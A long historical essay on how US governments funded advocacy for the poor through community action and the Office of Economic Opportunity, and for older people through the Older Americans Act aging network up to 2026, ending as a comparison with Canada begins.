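In June 1965, Sam Yorty of Los Angeles and John Shelley of San Francisco proposed that the U.S. Conference of Mayors accuse OEO of fostering class struggle. The mayors preferred to press their case in private, and they could do so through Vice President Hubert Humphrey, a former mayor of Minneapolis whom Johnson had made his liaison with the cities in March. By May 5, when Humphrey welcomed a group of mayors in *Remarks of Vice President Hubert H. Humphrey* (Humphrey, 1965), he was already holding his third such conference.

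The Budget Bureau had taken up community action in 1963 as a way to coordinate federal programs in one place, and had not expected it to cause conflict with city halls. In September 1965 the bureau's director, Charles Schultze, warned Johnson that OEO had alienated the mayors by setting up political organizers, as the journalist Eric Felten (2022) recounts. Schultze thought the government should not be organizing poor people politically, and Johnson noted that he agreed. That November the press reported that the bureau wanted poor people to help carry out the programs more than to design them.

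### Johnson and Daley on Christmas Eve

Johnson expressed his view in a telephone call with Mayor Richard Daley of Chicago on December 24, 1965. The day before, four protesters from Syracuse had camped outside Johnson's Texas ranch, angry that OEO had stopped paying for their organizing directly, and the police had arrested them. Johnson told Daley that "your poverty group from Syracuse" was down there "giving me hell". Daley replied that such people cared more about agitating a problem than solving it. He said that letting only the poor control the programs was like letting only the soldiers control the army, with no generals or scientists.

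McKee, Matthews and Selverstone point out in *Lyndon B. Johnson and Richard J. Daley on 24 December 1965* that Johnson did not defend the participation rule. He complained about money instead. OEO's director, Sargent Shriver, had asked for $2 billion and "started a damn revolution", and Johnson had allowed him $1.5 billion for the year. He said any increase in the next budget would have to go to the war in Vietnam. He also asked what would happen if Shriver left "with a blast". Daley advised him to hold the poverty budget steady or raise it very slightly, so that nobody could say he had cut it.

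Daley was unusual among mayors because he already controlled his city's program, but many others shared his opinion of control by the poor, according to the Miller Center's *Mayor Daley on the Community Action Program*. The White House let the budget stop growing and considered moving other programs out of OEO, but it did not try to abolish community action. In a July memorandum, *Reorganization of OEO*, Schultze (1966) advised that everything except community action could go to other departments, with minor exceptions, which would have left OEO with the program that had made it the most enemies.

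### Guaranteed seats, then local control

The 1964 Act had not said how many board seats poor people should have, and Congress addressed that first. According to Time's *Poverty*, Shriver had given up on special elections after the tiny turnouts in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Cleveland. Under the *Economic Opportunity Amendments of 1966*, OEO could not fund a community action program after March 1, 1967 unless representatives of the poor made up at least one-third of its board. Residents of poor areas had to choose these representatives, and anyone representing a district had to live in it. Groups that felt left out, such as minorities or the elderly, could petition for seats. The law also barred agencies from using money, services or staff in ways that helped a party or candidate.

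This bill faced opposition from both supporters and opponents of antipoverty programs. Republicans offered more than twenty-five amendments to cut, rearrange or abolish OEO. Adam Clayton Powell, the Harlem congressman who chaired the House committee that oversaw the program, charged that politicians had turned it into "giant fiestas of political patronage". He held up the bill, partly because OEO, hoping to quiet its critics, wanted to give mayors a veto over local projects. LaRochelle (2023), in *A Mission Without Precedent*, allows that Powell may have been protecting participation, but his colleagues were also moving to take away his chairmanship, and he may have wanted to show that he could still use it.

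Congress provided $1.6 billion, less than the $1.75 billion the administration wanted, and earmarked much of it. Shriver calculated that community action would get $66 million less than communities had spent in 1966. The same law entitled representatives of the poor to a third of the seats on community action boards but reduced what the boards could decide.

Riots broke out the next summer in Newark, Detroit and other cities. In polls afterward, 71 percent of white respondents thought somebody had organized the riots. Many critics blamed the antipoverty program. Shriver answered that almost every one of the 1,050 communities with an agency offered ample evidence that it had calmed people. Congress was again considering whether to renew OEO's authority, and OEO's supporters needed the votes of southern Democrats who distrusted it.

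Edith Green, an Oregon Democrat, supplied the compromise, an amendment that let a state or local government become the community action agency for its area or designate a nonprofit instead. Phil Landrum of Georgia, who had sponsored the 1964 bill in the House and then become a critic of community action, supported the renewal once it contained her amendment. The House approved the final version 247 to 149 on December 11, 1967, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > House > Vote 232*.

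U.S. Congress' *Public Law 90-222* (1967) kept the phrase "maximum feasible participation" but added rules for community action boards. A board could have at most 51 members. Public officials got one-third of the seats, if enough of them were willing to serve, and at least one-third went to people chosen democratically to represent the poor. Business, labor, churches, charities and other groups got the rest. On a full board with 17 members of each kind, the poor's representatives would need nine votes from the other two groups for a majority. They could serve no more than three consecutive years, or six in all. The same limit applied to the business and charity members but not to the officials, so a mayor's deputy could serve longer than the other members.

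Under the law, the board's power also depended on who ran the program, which mattered more than the seat count. If a nonprofit ran it, the board appointed senior staff, set the budget and approved the plans. If a city or county ran it, the board had only a right to "a full opportunity to participate". OEO could still choose a nonprofit without the local government's approval if that government submitted no satisfactory plan, failed to carry one out, or did not want to run the program.

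Few governments used their new power. According to City of Rockford, local officials kept more than 95 percent of the existing agencies, including most of those in the Deep South. The exceptions were mainly in big cities and in California, where a federally funded legal program for rural workers had successfully sued Governor Ronald Reagan. Reagan then urged counties to take over their agencies, and about half of the state's agencies became public bodies.

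This need not mean that the mayors had been satisfied all along. Some, like Daley, had nothing to take over. Others got a third of the board seats without having to run the program, and a mayor who could replace an agency could expect it to respond to his concerns. After 1967, a group that wanted federal money to confront city hall usually had to get it through a body that city hall had approved.

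### Nixon, the courts and the block grant

Gaither doubted that antipoverty programs could survive without a president behind them. "There's just no constituency there," he said, and noted that the programs got into trouble almost as soon as Johnson left office. Richard Nixon moved several of OEO's programs to other departments during his first term. After his reelection in 1972, he left community action out of his budget and put Howard Phillips, a conservative activist, in charge of OEO with instructions to dismantle it.

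In a 1975 report, the National Advisory Council on Economic Opportunity, whose members were presidential appointees, summarized the 1973 arguments for and against a separate agency. Opponents said that it isolated poor people from everyone else, that established departments had already taken over its successful programs, and that cities would pay for the local agencies themselves if they valued them. Defenders pointed to the 22 million Americans who were still poor and to what their poverty cost other taxpayers.

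The courts blocked the shutdown on other grounds. Employees and local agencies sued, and a federal judge ruled in April 1973 that a president could not shut down a program by leaving it out of a budget request when Congress had authorized and funded it. In a second case, the court found that Phillips was serving unlawfully, because Nixon had never submitted his name to the Senate. Phillips left that summer.

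The advisory council credited community action's survival to citizens and to public servants "at every level of government". Thousands of officials had by then spent years on the boards, and the City of Rockford's history calls this tie to the local establishment a source of strength. The Green amendment had reassured mayors by weakening the poor's claim to control. If that history is right, the amendment also gave the agencies the establishment allies who helped save them from Nixon.

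A law that Gerald Ford signed on January 4, 1975 replaced OEO with a Community Services Administration, which kept most of OEO's staff. The law also cut the federal share of local costs. The local agencies feared they would not survive the cut, while the advisory council welcomed it as a way to get local governments more involved. An agency that needs more of its funding from city hall has another reason not to protest against it.

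Reagan succeeded where Nixon had failed, which LaRochelle attributes largely to management. Nixon's attempt was haphazard and openly political, whereas Reagan gave the job to Dwight Ink, an experienced administrator. Reagan also had the support of Congress. The 1981 budget law that ended the Community Services Administration also turned dozens of other programs into block grants, lump sums that states spend under broad rules. The agency closed on September 30, 1981, and about 1,000 federal employees lost their jobs, according to *History of the Community Service Block Grant* by INCAA, the association of Indiana's community action agencies.

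The local agencies lost money but stayed open. The separate agency in Washington was gone, and the new Community Services Block Grant went to state governments, which the 1964 Act had largely bypassed. The states passed the money on, and agencies that the old administration had recognized remained eligible for it.

### Was it a mistake, a bribe or a school?

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of the program's planners, finished *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969) just before joining Nixon's staff. He argued that the planners had used one phrase for several incompatible ideas. Budget officials wanted efficient coordination, while Alinsky's followers wanted conflict. Shriver's circle, many of them from the Peace Corps, wanted to deliver services, and others hoped to make poor people effective in ordinary politics. "The government did not know what it was doing," he wrote. In his account, it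 had adopted an untested theory from social scientists, and some local programs had paid young radicals who used poor people as a "battering ram" against elected local leaders. He thought the poor gained little, while the working-class whites whose support any majority for social reform needed grew resentful. Kirkus Reviews called the book a "strenuously disengaged" reconstruction of an administrative disaster.

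Moynihan's account of the drafting holds up well, given how little the drafters and Congress had settled, but he had less support for treating the confrontations as typical. The psychologist Kenneth Clark and the writer Jeannette Hopkins examined a dozen cities' programs in *A Relevant War Against Poverty* (1968) and found that poor people had gained little real influence in most of them. They thought the poor had too little power, whereas Moynihan thought their organizers had too much license. The historian Allen Matusow, whom Felten quotes, found that some agencies served established institutions and others stirred up class and racial strife. A handful of the second kind was enough to enrage the mayors, so the revolt does not show that most of the money paid for confrontation.

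Richard Cloward, whose theory of delinquency had helped inspire community action, and his colleague Frances Fox Piven argued that the friction with mayors was part of the plan. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), they wrote that governments expand relief when the poor become disorderly and cut it back when order returns. In their account, Democratic presidents in the 1960s needed the votes of Black people who had moved to northern cities, but white-run city governments gave these newcomers very little. Washington therefore paid neighborhood groups directly to press the cities into serving them. Jobs and board seats then drew neighborhood leaders away from protest, while larger welfare payments quieted their followers. The number of families on the main welfare program rose by about 800,000, or 107 percent, between the end of 1960 and early 1969, with most of the growth after 1964.

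Political scientists and sociologists tested the claim about relief. Robert Albritton (1979) attributed the growth of the rolls mainly to changes in federal law and found little sign that riots had caused it. Piven and Cloward disputed his methods, and Larry Isaac and William Kelly (1981), using national figures over several decades, found that welfare expanded after riots. These studies mostly do not address the claim about participation. Congress passed the Economic Opportunity Act before the largest riots, which fits that claim poorly. Johnson's call with Daley also fits it poorly, because a president who had wanted neighborhood groups to trouble the mayors would hardly have been so annoyed when they did. Still, a program can buy off protest leaders without anyone having planned it, and the history of the boards after 1967 fits that part of the argument fairly well.

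Later historians looked less at Washington and more at the people the program hired. The essays in *The War on Poverty: A New Grassroots History* (2011), edited by Annelise Orleck and Lisa Gayle Hazirjian, follow local programs into the 1970s, well past the point where most political histories stop. Orleck's own work describes welfare mothers in Las Vegas who moved from protest marches to running a clinic and a library with federal money. The sociologist Nancy Naples interviewed women who had worked for community action agencies in New York and Philadelphia and found many still active in their neighborhoods two decades later. These writers see the program's main result as a generation of people, very often Black women, who had learned to chair a meeting, read a budget and question an official.

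Historians understandably write about places where something happened, so their evidence underrepresents places where little did. There are few interviews and fewer books about towns whose agencies only handed out surplus food. Many of the women in these accounts had also been active in churches, tenant groups or the civil rights movement before federal money arrived, and might have led something else without it.

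### What the studies measured

The political scientists David Greenstone and Paul Peterson compared the program in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit in *Race and Authority in Urban Politics* (1973). All five cities worked under the same federal law, so the differences among them had to come largely from local politics. New York's program gave neighborhood representatives the most influence, and Chicago's gave them the least. An earlier essay by Greenstone and Peterson found that a strong party organization could settle disputes and distribute money quickly, while cities that shared power with neighborhood representatives took longer to spend it. They concluded that the program mattered less for reducing poverty than for opening city politics to Black residents. Five cities are too few to separate the effect of a party machine from everything else that distinguishes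 Chicago from New York, but the comparison does show that the words "maximum feasible" did little by themselves to determine how much influence neighborhood representatives had.

Peter Eisinger (1979) surveyed Black elected officials in the 1970s and found that a sizeable minority had earlier worked for a community action agency or served on its board. This is some of the most direct evidence that the program trained leaders. Like the historians' interviews, however, the survey cannot establish how many of these officials would have won office without that experience, because ambitious people would have sought out these positions and the survey covered only those who won. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 was also adding Black voters, and so Black officials, in the same years.

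In Mississippi, the civil rights movement also influenced where antipoverty money went. The sociologist Kenneth Andrews (2001) combined funding records for the state's counties from 1965 to 1971 with close study of a few of them. Counties where the movement had built lasting organizations, with their own leaders and resources, later received more antipoverty money than other counties, even after he allowed for differences such as the number of poor people. Local white leaders often tried to set up an agency first so that they could control it, and they met less resistance where the movement was weak. The Child Development Group's preschools had also grown out of the movement. Federal money could strengthen an existing group, but Andrews's results give less reason to think that it could create one.

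The economists Martha Bailey and Nicolas Duquette (2014) assembled state and county records of OEO spending to see whether politics had determined who got it. New Deal money had often gone where it might win votes. OEO's money "flowed to poor and nonwhite areas" (quoted in LaRochelle), and short-term electoral advantage seems to have played a minor part. This counts against a simple version of Piven and Cloward's argument, in which the White House bought votes, though Piven and Cloward could reply that the Democrats' future voters lived in poor Black neighborhoods. The finding also helps to explain Gaither's worry about constituencies, since an agency that funds people with little power gains few powerful defenders.

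Researchers have since measured the effects of community action's services more precisely than its political effects. Bailey and Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2015) compared counties that got federally funded health centers early with counties that got them later or not at all, and found that the centers cut death rates among people 50 and older by about 2 percent. They could use records of clinic openings and deaths, but no similar records exist of a neighborhood's ability to make itself heard. The case for community action as a patron of advocacy therefore still rests mostly on interviews, small comparisons and surveys of people who succeeded.

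### The program today

About 1,000 community action agencies still operate. Most of their money comes from larger programs they run under contract, such as Head Start and help with heating bills. The block grant is a small part of their income, but it can pay for planning, staff and whatever the other contracts do not cover, which makes it close to an operating grant. States must pass at least 90 percent of the block grant to local agencies.

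The 1967 board rule remains largely unchanged. At a nonprofit agency, elected officials or their representatives hold one-third of the seats, people chosen democratically to represent low-income residents hold at least one-third, and members from business, labor, religious and other groups hold the rest. A public agency may have a similar board or use another method specified by its state to involve low-income people in decisions. Federal law does not require the representatives of low-income residents to be poor. In practice, an agency may fill their seats through a neighborhood meeting or a vote at a Head Start center.

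The political limits are now much tighter than in 1966. An agency may not use the grant, or staff paid from it, in any way that ties the program to a candidate or election, even through nonpartisan activity. It may not drive voters to the polls or register them. Registering voters was among the first things the Syracuse trainees did with their federal money. The 1964 idea survives only inside the agency, where representatives of the poor may still question a budget or vote against a director's plan.

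Presidents of both parties have tried to cut the grant. Barack Obama, a former community organizer, proposed in 2011 to reduce it by about half, and in his State of the Union address he named community action as something he cared about deeply but would cut. Donald Trump's first-term budgets proposed to end the grant, but Congress kept funding it. Congress provided $770 million for fiscal 2024 and about the same for 2025. In May 2025 Trump proposed no funding for the program in 2026.

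## How the Older Americans Act made public agencies into advocates, 1965–2026

On July 14, 1965, during the mayors' revolt against community action, Lyndon Johnson signed the Older Americans Act. The law created a small federal office, the Administration on Aging, and offered the states money to plan services for older people. As Congress expanded it in the 1970s, the act gave the job of advocating for older people mostly to officials, whereas community action had reserved board seats for the people it served. A county office that arranges home-delivered meals, for example, must by law also monitor and comment on the county's budget.

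### From Washington to the county office

To get a grant, a state had to name an agency on aging, write a plan and distribute the money. Congress provided only $7.5 million for the first year. In 1972 it added a national meals program. The next year it required the states to divide their territory into planning areas and choose an area agency on aging for each. Area agencies plan and pay for services such as meals, rides and help at home. Grants to tribes followed in 1978. The U.S. Code's chapter on *Programs for Older Americans* defines the aging network as these agencies, together with the service providers and universities that get money under the Act.

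There are now more than 600 area agencies. About two in five are independent nonprofits, and most of the others belong to a county, a city or a regional council of local governments. A state's share of the federal money depends mainly on how many people over 60 live there, and the state divides it among its area agencies using its own formula. An area agency then contracts with local providers, such as a church kitchen that cooks lunches. It normally needs the state's permission to cook the meals itself. An agency that buys its meals from others has less reason to defend any one kitchen, but it still has strong reason to defend the meals budget.

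Each area agency also has an advisory council. Under the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare*, its members include older people who use or could use the services, family caregivers, service providers, business people and local elected officials. The council may advise the agency on anything related to its plan, but the law gives it no power to hire the director or approve the budget. The board of a nonprofit community action agency could do both. The Act also asks area agencies to work, if possible, with organizations that were community action agencies in 1981, and some of those now deliver the meals.

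### A duty to comment

Federal, state and area agencies all have a duty to advocate. The Administration on Aging must argue for older people inside the government and review federal policies that affect them. The Senate Aging Committee's *Older Americans Act*, a staff report on the law's first 25 years, described the agency as the chief federal advocate for the elderly. The U.S. Code requires a state agency to be "an effective and visible advocate" and to comment on all state plans, budgets and policies that affect older people. It must also give technical help to anyone representing their needs, so state staff may help a retirees' group prepare its case. Area agencies have the broadest duty, which covers local policies, programs, hearings, tax levies and "community actions".

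Suppose a county plans to end an evening bus route. The area agency can count the riders over 60, ask the dialysis clinic how its patients get home, and send a planner to the hearing with the figures. But the county does not have to reply, and the Act sets no minimum number of comments. An agency that stayed silent all year would probably face no penalty unless the state raised the matter when it next reviewed the agency's plan. Whether an agency speaks up therefore depends a good deal on who employs its director. A director who runs a county department would have to criticize her own employer's budget, while the head of an independent nonprofit can criticize it fairly freely.

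The regulations add some detail and room for discretion. The Administration for Community Living, which absorbed the Administration on Aging in 2012, updated the 1988 rules in its *Older Americans Act* (2024). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Advocacy responsibilities*, a state agency now comments on federal and local budgets and laws as well as the state's own, but it need recommend only changes that it considers "aligned with the interests identified in the Act". The Code's rule for local agencies, *Advocacy responsibilities of the area agency*, makes each one the public advocate for better "systems of services" in its area. That is narrower than the statute, which makes the agency the advocate for older individuals, who might want other things more than better services, such as a larger pension.

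An earlier version of *Advocacy responsibilities of the area agency* made clear that an agency's duty to advocate did not override the ban on using federal funds to lobby Congress. An area agency could use its grant to comment at a county hearing, but it needed other money to lobby Congress for a larger grant.

The Act's most combative advocates are the long-term care ombudsmen that every state must have. Their staff and volunteers investigate nursing home residents' complaints and can press for changes in the law. They often oppose private companies, and sometimes the state's own inspectors. Congress has protected this work by forbidding area agencies to spend less of their federal money on it than they did in 2019.

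### Jobs, conferences and model legislatures

The federal government also paid national organizations of and for older people, mostly to run a job program. The program began under the antipoverty laws in 1965, when the National Farmers Union got a grant to employ older farmers to work on roadside parks. Other national groups joined within a few years, including AARP, an association of retired teachers and other retirees that had grown by selling insurance to its members. Now called the Senior Community Service Employment Program, it pays poor people aged 55 and over to work part-time in places like libraries and senior centers. National nonprofits received 78 percent of the grant money in the mid-1990s, more than $320 million a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Top Ten Political Slush Funds*.

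The National Council of Senior Citizens depended on this job program more than any other large group did. It grew out of John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, had union backing, and lobbied hard for Medicare. Moffit, Wittmann and Griffin (1995), in *National Council of Senior Citizens Feeds Mostly at Public Trough*, found from the council's tax filing that $72.9 million of its $76 million in 1993 revenue, or 96 percent, came from government. About $61 million a year came from the job program and another $10 million from a similar one at the Environmental Protection Agency. The council also endorsed candidates, and its political action committee gave at least $85,000 to Democrats in the 1994 elections and nothing to Republicans.

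Moffit and colleagues wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted to end such grants, but their figures came from the council's own filing. The 96 percent figure overstates how much taxpayers paid for lobbying, because most of the money passed through the council to older workers as wages. The council could keep a payment toward overhead, such as rent and accounting. If that payment came to a tenth of the federal money, it would have been about $7.3 million, more than twice the council's $3 million from all other sources. Even a modest overhead allowance could therefore have made a large difference to an organization of that size.

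Governments also paid to bring older people's leaders together. Harry Truman held a national conference on aging in 1950, and the first White House Conference on Aging followed in 1961, according to AllGov's *Administration for Community Living*. Roughly once a decade, thousands of delegates met at these conferences in Washington and left with a list of demands that carried some official weight. Before the 1971 meeting, the National Council of Senior Citizens complained that the planners had given organized older people too small a part, and the Nixon White House gave them a larger one. In 1981, critics accused the Reagan administration of packing the committees with friendly delegates. The 2015 conference had no delegates because Congress had not provided for them.

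In 1973 Missouri tried a cheaper method, a "silver-haired legislature" elected by older residents. Its members met at the capitol, debated model bills and chose a few to urge the state legislature to pass. Other states copied it, usually with help from their aging agencies. The volunteer members could lobby more freely than the officials who helped organize them.

### The Senate's challenge in 1995

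Senator Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican who wanted to slow the growth of Social Security and Medicare, held two days of hearings on AARP in June 1995. AARP had more than 30 million members and had received $86 million a year in federal grants. An official of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, said about 22 percent of AARP's 1992 revenue came from the federal government. Simpson complained that the government was paying an organization that constantly lobbied it to spend more (Senate Finance Committee, *Business and Financial Practices of the AARP*, 1995).

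One of his witnesses was Mancur Olson, whose work on free riders explains why some interests need a patron, though he did not recommend patronage as a remedy. He told the senators that grants, tax breaks and reduced postal rates help large lobbies sell insurance and other benefits to members for less than ordinary businesses charge, and spend the surplus on politics. He thought subsidies worsened an existing imbalance because they went to groups that had already organized, while consumers and taxpayers still had no powerful lobby.

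Olson also thought this kind of income let leaders ignore their members. Simpson cited an AARP survey in which 79 percent of members favored a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution, which AARP had lobbied against. Olson agreed that organizations often take positions their members oppose, though he added that he opposed the amendment himself. The survey weakens Simpson's case a little, because 53 percent of members also mentioned a way the amendment would hurt them.

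AARP's leaders replied that the grants paid for services, and that the association put in more of its own money than it recovered in overhead. In 1994 its job program served about 14,000 people and moved 49 percent of them into ordinary jobs, compared with a federal target of 20 percent. Horace Deets, the executive director, said that losing the grants would not really affect AARP's finances. That claim was more plausible for AARP than it would have been for the National Council of Senior Citizens. Lawrence Smedley, who ran the National Council, said that a coalition of 41 aging organizations unanimously felt Simpson was picking on AARP for being the biggest (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

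On July 24 Simpson offered an amendment to a lobbying bill to bar all federal money, including contracts and loans, for organizations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers social welfare groups that may lobby without limit. According to the Congressional Record (1995), he told the Senate that the amendment would not affect charities and that groups wanting grants could reorganize as charities. The surviving rule, in the U.S. Code's section on *Exempt Organizations*, applies only to 501(c)(4) groups that lobby, and Congress exempted contracts from it in 1996.

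Supporters of the ban complained in the Heritage Foundation's *Special Interests Still Get Your Money* that it had a large loophole. The groups largely did what Simpson had suggested. AARP moved its job program to its charitable foundation, and a sister charity took over the National Council's program. The grants continued, but they went to the charities instead of the lobbying organizations. The council closed in 2001, and the union-backed Alliance for Retired Americans replaced it.

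### An association of agencies

The agencies had also formed their own associations. State officials founded one in 1964, now called ADvancing States, and in 1975 the area agencies founded the National Association of Area Agencies on Aging, renamed USAging in 2021. USAging trains its members and runs a federally funded referral line for older people and their families. It also collects dues from the area agencies, which Congress funds, and lobbies Congress to renew the Older Americans Act and spend more under it.

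When the House failed to renew the Act in December 2024, USAging (2024) said it represented the "local leaders" who support older adults and their caregivers. Its chief executive, Sandy Markwood, identified its members as area agencies and Native American aging programs. Older people are the members' clients, but they do not elect USAging's leaders or pay its dues.

USAging's *Legislative Updates* for 2026 reflect this. All eleven headlines dated from January to November were about federal funding, government shutdowns or the renewal of the Act, and one was "Wins for the Aging Network!" None was about Social Security checks or Medicare premiums, which matter far more to most older people's budgets, although other groups, especially AARP, cover those issues.

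Agencies and their clients agree on most of what USAging asks for. More money for meals, for example, feeds more people and keeps staff employed. They are more likely to differ over how to divide the money, since some clients might prefer cash or a different provider. Many area agencies now also sell services to health insurers, which could draw staff away from people whose care no insurer will pay for. Congress evidently saw this risk, because the Act requires agencies to disclose such contracts and protect the public purpose of their services. USAging therefore speaks mainly for agencies, and for older people where their interests overlap. It is a good source on whether a rural county has a waiting list for meals, but less reliable on whether older people would prefer cash.

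### How strong was the gray lobby?

Researchers have disagreed for half a century about whether this organizing gave older people much power. In *The Gray Lobby* (1976), the political scientist Henry Pratt argued that it had. The Townsend clubs of the 1930s, which demanded $200 a month for everyone over 60, attracted huge numbers and then collapsed. Pratt thought the groups founded after the Second World War lasted because they had steadier money. AARP got money from insurance, the National Council of Senior Citizens from unions, and the National Council on the Aging from foundations and government grants. They also found officials willing to deal with them. In his account, they used the 1971 White House conference well, and the next year Congress raised Social Security benefits by 20 percent and tied later increases to inflation.

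The political scientist Robert Binstock doubted that the organizations had much influence. In *Interest-Group Liberalism and the Politics of Aging* (1972) he granted that they had access to officials, who liked to show that they had consulted the elderly. But older people did not vote as a bloc, so the groups could not deliver or withhold their votes. He later called the threat of an old-age vote an "electoral bluff". He thought politicians and civil servants had led on Social Security and Medicare, while the groups mostly won small extensions of programs that employed professionals, and the poorest older people gained little. It is hard to tell how much the groups contributed to the 1972 increase, because Wilbur Mills, the House's chief tax writer, was running for president when he took it up.

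Events in the late 1980s partly supported both of them. AARP backed a 1988 law that expanded Medicare and charged better-off beneficiaries for it. Many older people were furious, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year. As Binstock would have expected, AARP could not control the people it claimed to represent. But older people had forced the repeal against the advice of their largest organization.

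*The Aging Enterprise* (1979), by the sociologist Carroll Estes, examined who gained from the Older Americans Act. The title referred to the agencies, providers, professionals and interest groups that made their living from serving the old. Estes argued that the Act treated poverty and isolation in old age as problems for experts to manage with services, when their causes lay in low incomes and in work and retirement policies that pushed older people aside. Planning bodies then multiplied, and their advocacy tended to favor more planning and more services. The current regulation, which provides for an advocate for systems of services, fits her description well. Her critique is weaker as a case against the services. A hot lunch helps a housebound woman even if other people earn salaries from providing it, and Congress was raising pensions in the same decade.

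The best evidence on older people's political activity concerns Social Security rather than the Older Americans Act. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell analyzed decades of surveys. Older people were less active in politics than younger adults in the early 1950s, when Social Security paid small benefits to a minority of them. As the program grew, older people became the more active group. Campbell identified several ways the program could have caused this. Pensions gave older people money, and also time, by letting them retire. Pensions also gave them a large personal stake in what Congress did and made them a group that parties and organizations found worth recruiting.

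Education and health were also improving in these years, so the long trend alone cannot prove the point. But Campbell found that after threats to Social Security, such as the cuts Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981, older people wrote to Congress in unusual numbers and younger people did not. She also found that poorer retirees, who depended on the program most, were more active on Social Security than richer ones, although richer Americans usually do more of nearly everything in politics. Education does not easily explain either pattern.

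If Campbell is right, the government created an active constituency mainly by paying people directly, without funding anyone to organize them. Pratt moved some way toward this view in *Gray Agendas* (1993), a comparison of the United States, Canada and Britain, where he emphasized that public pensions had come before strong pensioners' organizations and had helped to produce them. Social Security now pays out more than $1.5 trillion a year, while spending under the Older Americans Act is a little over $2 billion. The aging network probably accounts for very little of older Americans' political strength, but it applies some of that strength to local matters, such as bus routes, that a national pension lobby wouldn't hear about.

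### Why the mayors did not revolt

Richard Nixon vetoed an early version of the law creating area agencies, partly over its cost, but signed a revised one in May 1973. That spring his appointee was also trying to close the Office of Economic Opportunity. Nixon could accept the area agencies but not the Office in part because the aging money went through state governments, which chose the local agencies. Local governments could serve as area agencies themselves, and since 1984 a state naming a new one has had to offer many of them the right of first refusal. Mayors had won similar power over community action in 1967, after two years of conflict, while local officials had it in the aging network more or less from the start.

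The advocacy was also milder. A planner's comments on a draft budget bother a mayor less than a crowd of welfare applicants in the lobby does, and the planner may well be the mayor's employee. The network's lunch sites brought older people together every weekday, but few agencies used them to organize protests.

The people the network served mattered at least as much. Every congressional district has older voters, most politicians have older parents, and most people hope to grow old. The rules forbid providers to limit services to people below a set income, so the clients have always included middle-class people who vote regularly. Most clients were white, whereas community action's money went heavily to Black neighborhoods at the height of the civil rights movement. Race probably explains some of the difference in how officials reacted, but its effect is hard to separate from that of program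 design, since community action gave its clients a share of control while the aging network mostly provided meals.

Older people also met George McDowell's conditions for a useful constituency unusually well. They were easy to find, they knew who provided their meals, and many had time to write to Congress. These qualities also meant they needed a patron less than almost any other group the government served. But the Act directs area agencies to focus all their work, including advocacy, on low-income minority and rural older people, who need a patron more.

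### Cuts, renewals and a reorganization since 2024

The Act's latest authorization expired in September 2024. Its programs can continue as long as Congress funds them, but the rules go out of date. A Senate committee had approved a renewal by 20 votes to 1, according to the Senior Citizens League's *Federal Aging Programs Receive Funding Boost in Senate Committee*, but the renewal died in December 2024 with the larger package that contained it.

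The Administration for Community Living is the federal agency at the head of the network. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would divide the agency's work among three other parts of the department, according to Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration To Close Agency Promoting Community Living For People With IDD* (2025). Layoffs began within days. The president's 2026 budget instead proposed folding the agency into a new Administration for Children, Families, and Communities, according to KFF, a health policy research group. The Trump administration also withheld, and later released, more than $1 billion that Congress had provided for the Act's programs.

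The agency was by law older people's advocate inside the government, but it could hardly campaign against its own superiors. Outside groups objected instead. In statements collected in the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *US HHS Announces Massive Reduction in Workforce, Reorganizes ACL*, AARP and the National Council on Aging asked the department to protect the programs, while the National Alliance for Caregiving objected to dissolving the agency. A year later, members of Congress were still requesting money for the agency by name. Bloomberg Law's *Health Department Workers Face Fresh Layoffs, Reclassifications* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the department was completing layoffs it had announced earlier.

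Congress protected funding for aging programs better than it protected the office. The administration's 2026 request would have ended many of these programs, but lawmakers kept most of them funded at about the same level, which LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers, called a "huge win". The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Elder services funding in the 2026 budget bill* (2026) reported that some groups welcomed the law, signed in early February, while others thought it fell far short of older people's needs. AgeGuide, an area agency in Illinois, told readers in its *Federal Appropriations Update* (2026) that "advocacy works". Advocacy may well have helped, but Congress also rejected many of the administration's other proposed cuts that winter, including some to programs with weaker lobbies.

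The president asked for level funding for 2027. In June a House committee approved $1.062 billion for meals, up $3 million, or about 0.3 percent, according to Meals on Wheels America (2026). That funding would buy fewer meals if food prices rose by more than that. The job program was in more danger, and the National Council on Aging asked supporters to help save it in *Current Federal Budget and Appropriations for Aging Services Programs*.

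On July 14, 2026, sixty-one years to the day after Johnson signed the Act, the Senate passed a renewal by unanimous consent (Congressional Record, 2026). The next day, USAging, ADvancing States, Meals on Wheels America, the National Council on Aging (NCOA) and NANASP, which represents meal and service programs, wrote to the leaders of the responsible House committee, asking them to complete the renewal before the end of the year (USAging et al., 2026). None of the five is a mass membership organization of older people. As of November 18, USAging had reported no House vote. That day it told members that a Senate committee had proposed level funding for most aging programs in 2027. Temporary government funding runs out on December 11, according to LeadingAge (2026).

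## Canada, the United States and Britain: funding advocates and cutting them off, 1969–2026

In 1969 Canada made English and French its official languages, and the federal government soon began paying organizations to speak for people whose official language was in the minority where they lived. Within a few years the Secretary of State's department, which was responsible for citizenship, was also funding ethnic associations and women's groups. Advocacy was the main job of many of these groups, and they often got operating grants to do it, whereas American aging agencies mainly planned services and advocated as well.

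### Grants for national unity

Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government feared that Quebec would leave the country. Separatists argued that French could survive only in a Quebec that governed itself. A lively French-speaking association in Manitoba or Ontario was evidence against that argument, and it gave its members a reason to look to Ottawa for protection. But the bilingualism policy annoyed many Canadians of Ukrainian, German and other descent, who felt left out. In 1971 Trudeau responded with a policy of multiculturalism, and grants to ethnic organizations followed.

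In *Interests of State* (1993), the political scientist Leslie Pal argued that officials gave this funding to advance the state's own interests, above all national unity. A reviewer for the Canadian Book Review Annual thought Pal's opening chapters neglected relevant work in political sociology, but found the account of how officials ran the programs extremely useful.

Pal's explanation fits language groups better than women's groups, whose demands had little to do with Quebec. Status of Women Canada's *Women's Program Evaluation Report & Management Response* (2006) traces the Women's Program to 1973 and a recommendation by a royal commission on the status of women.

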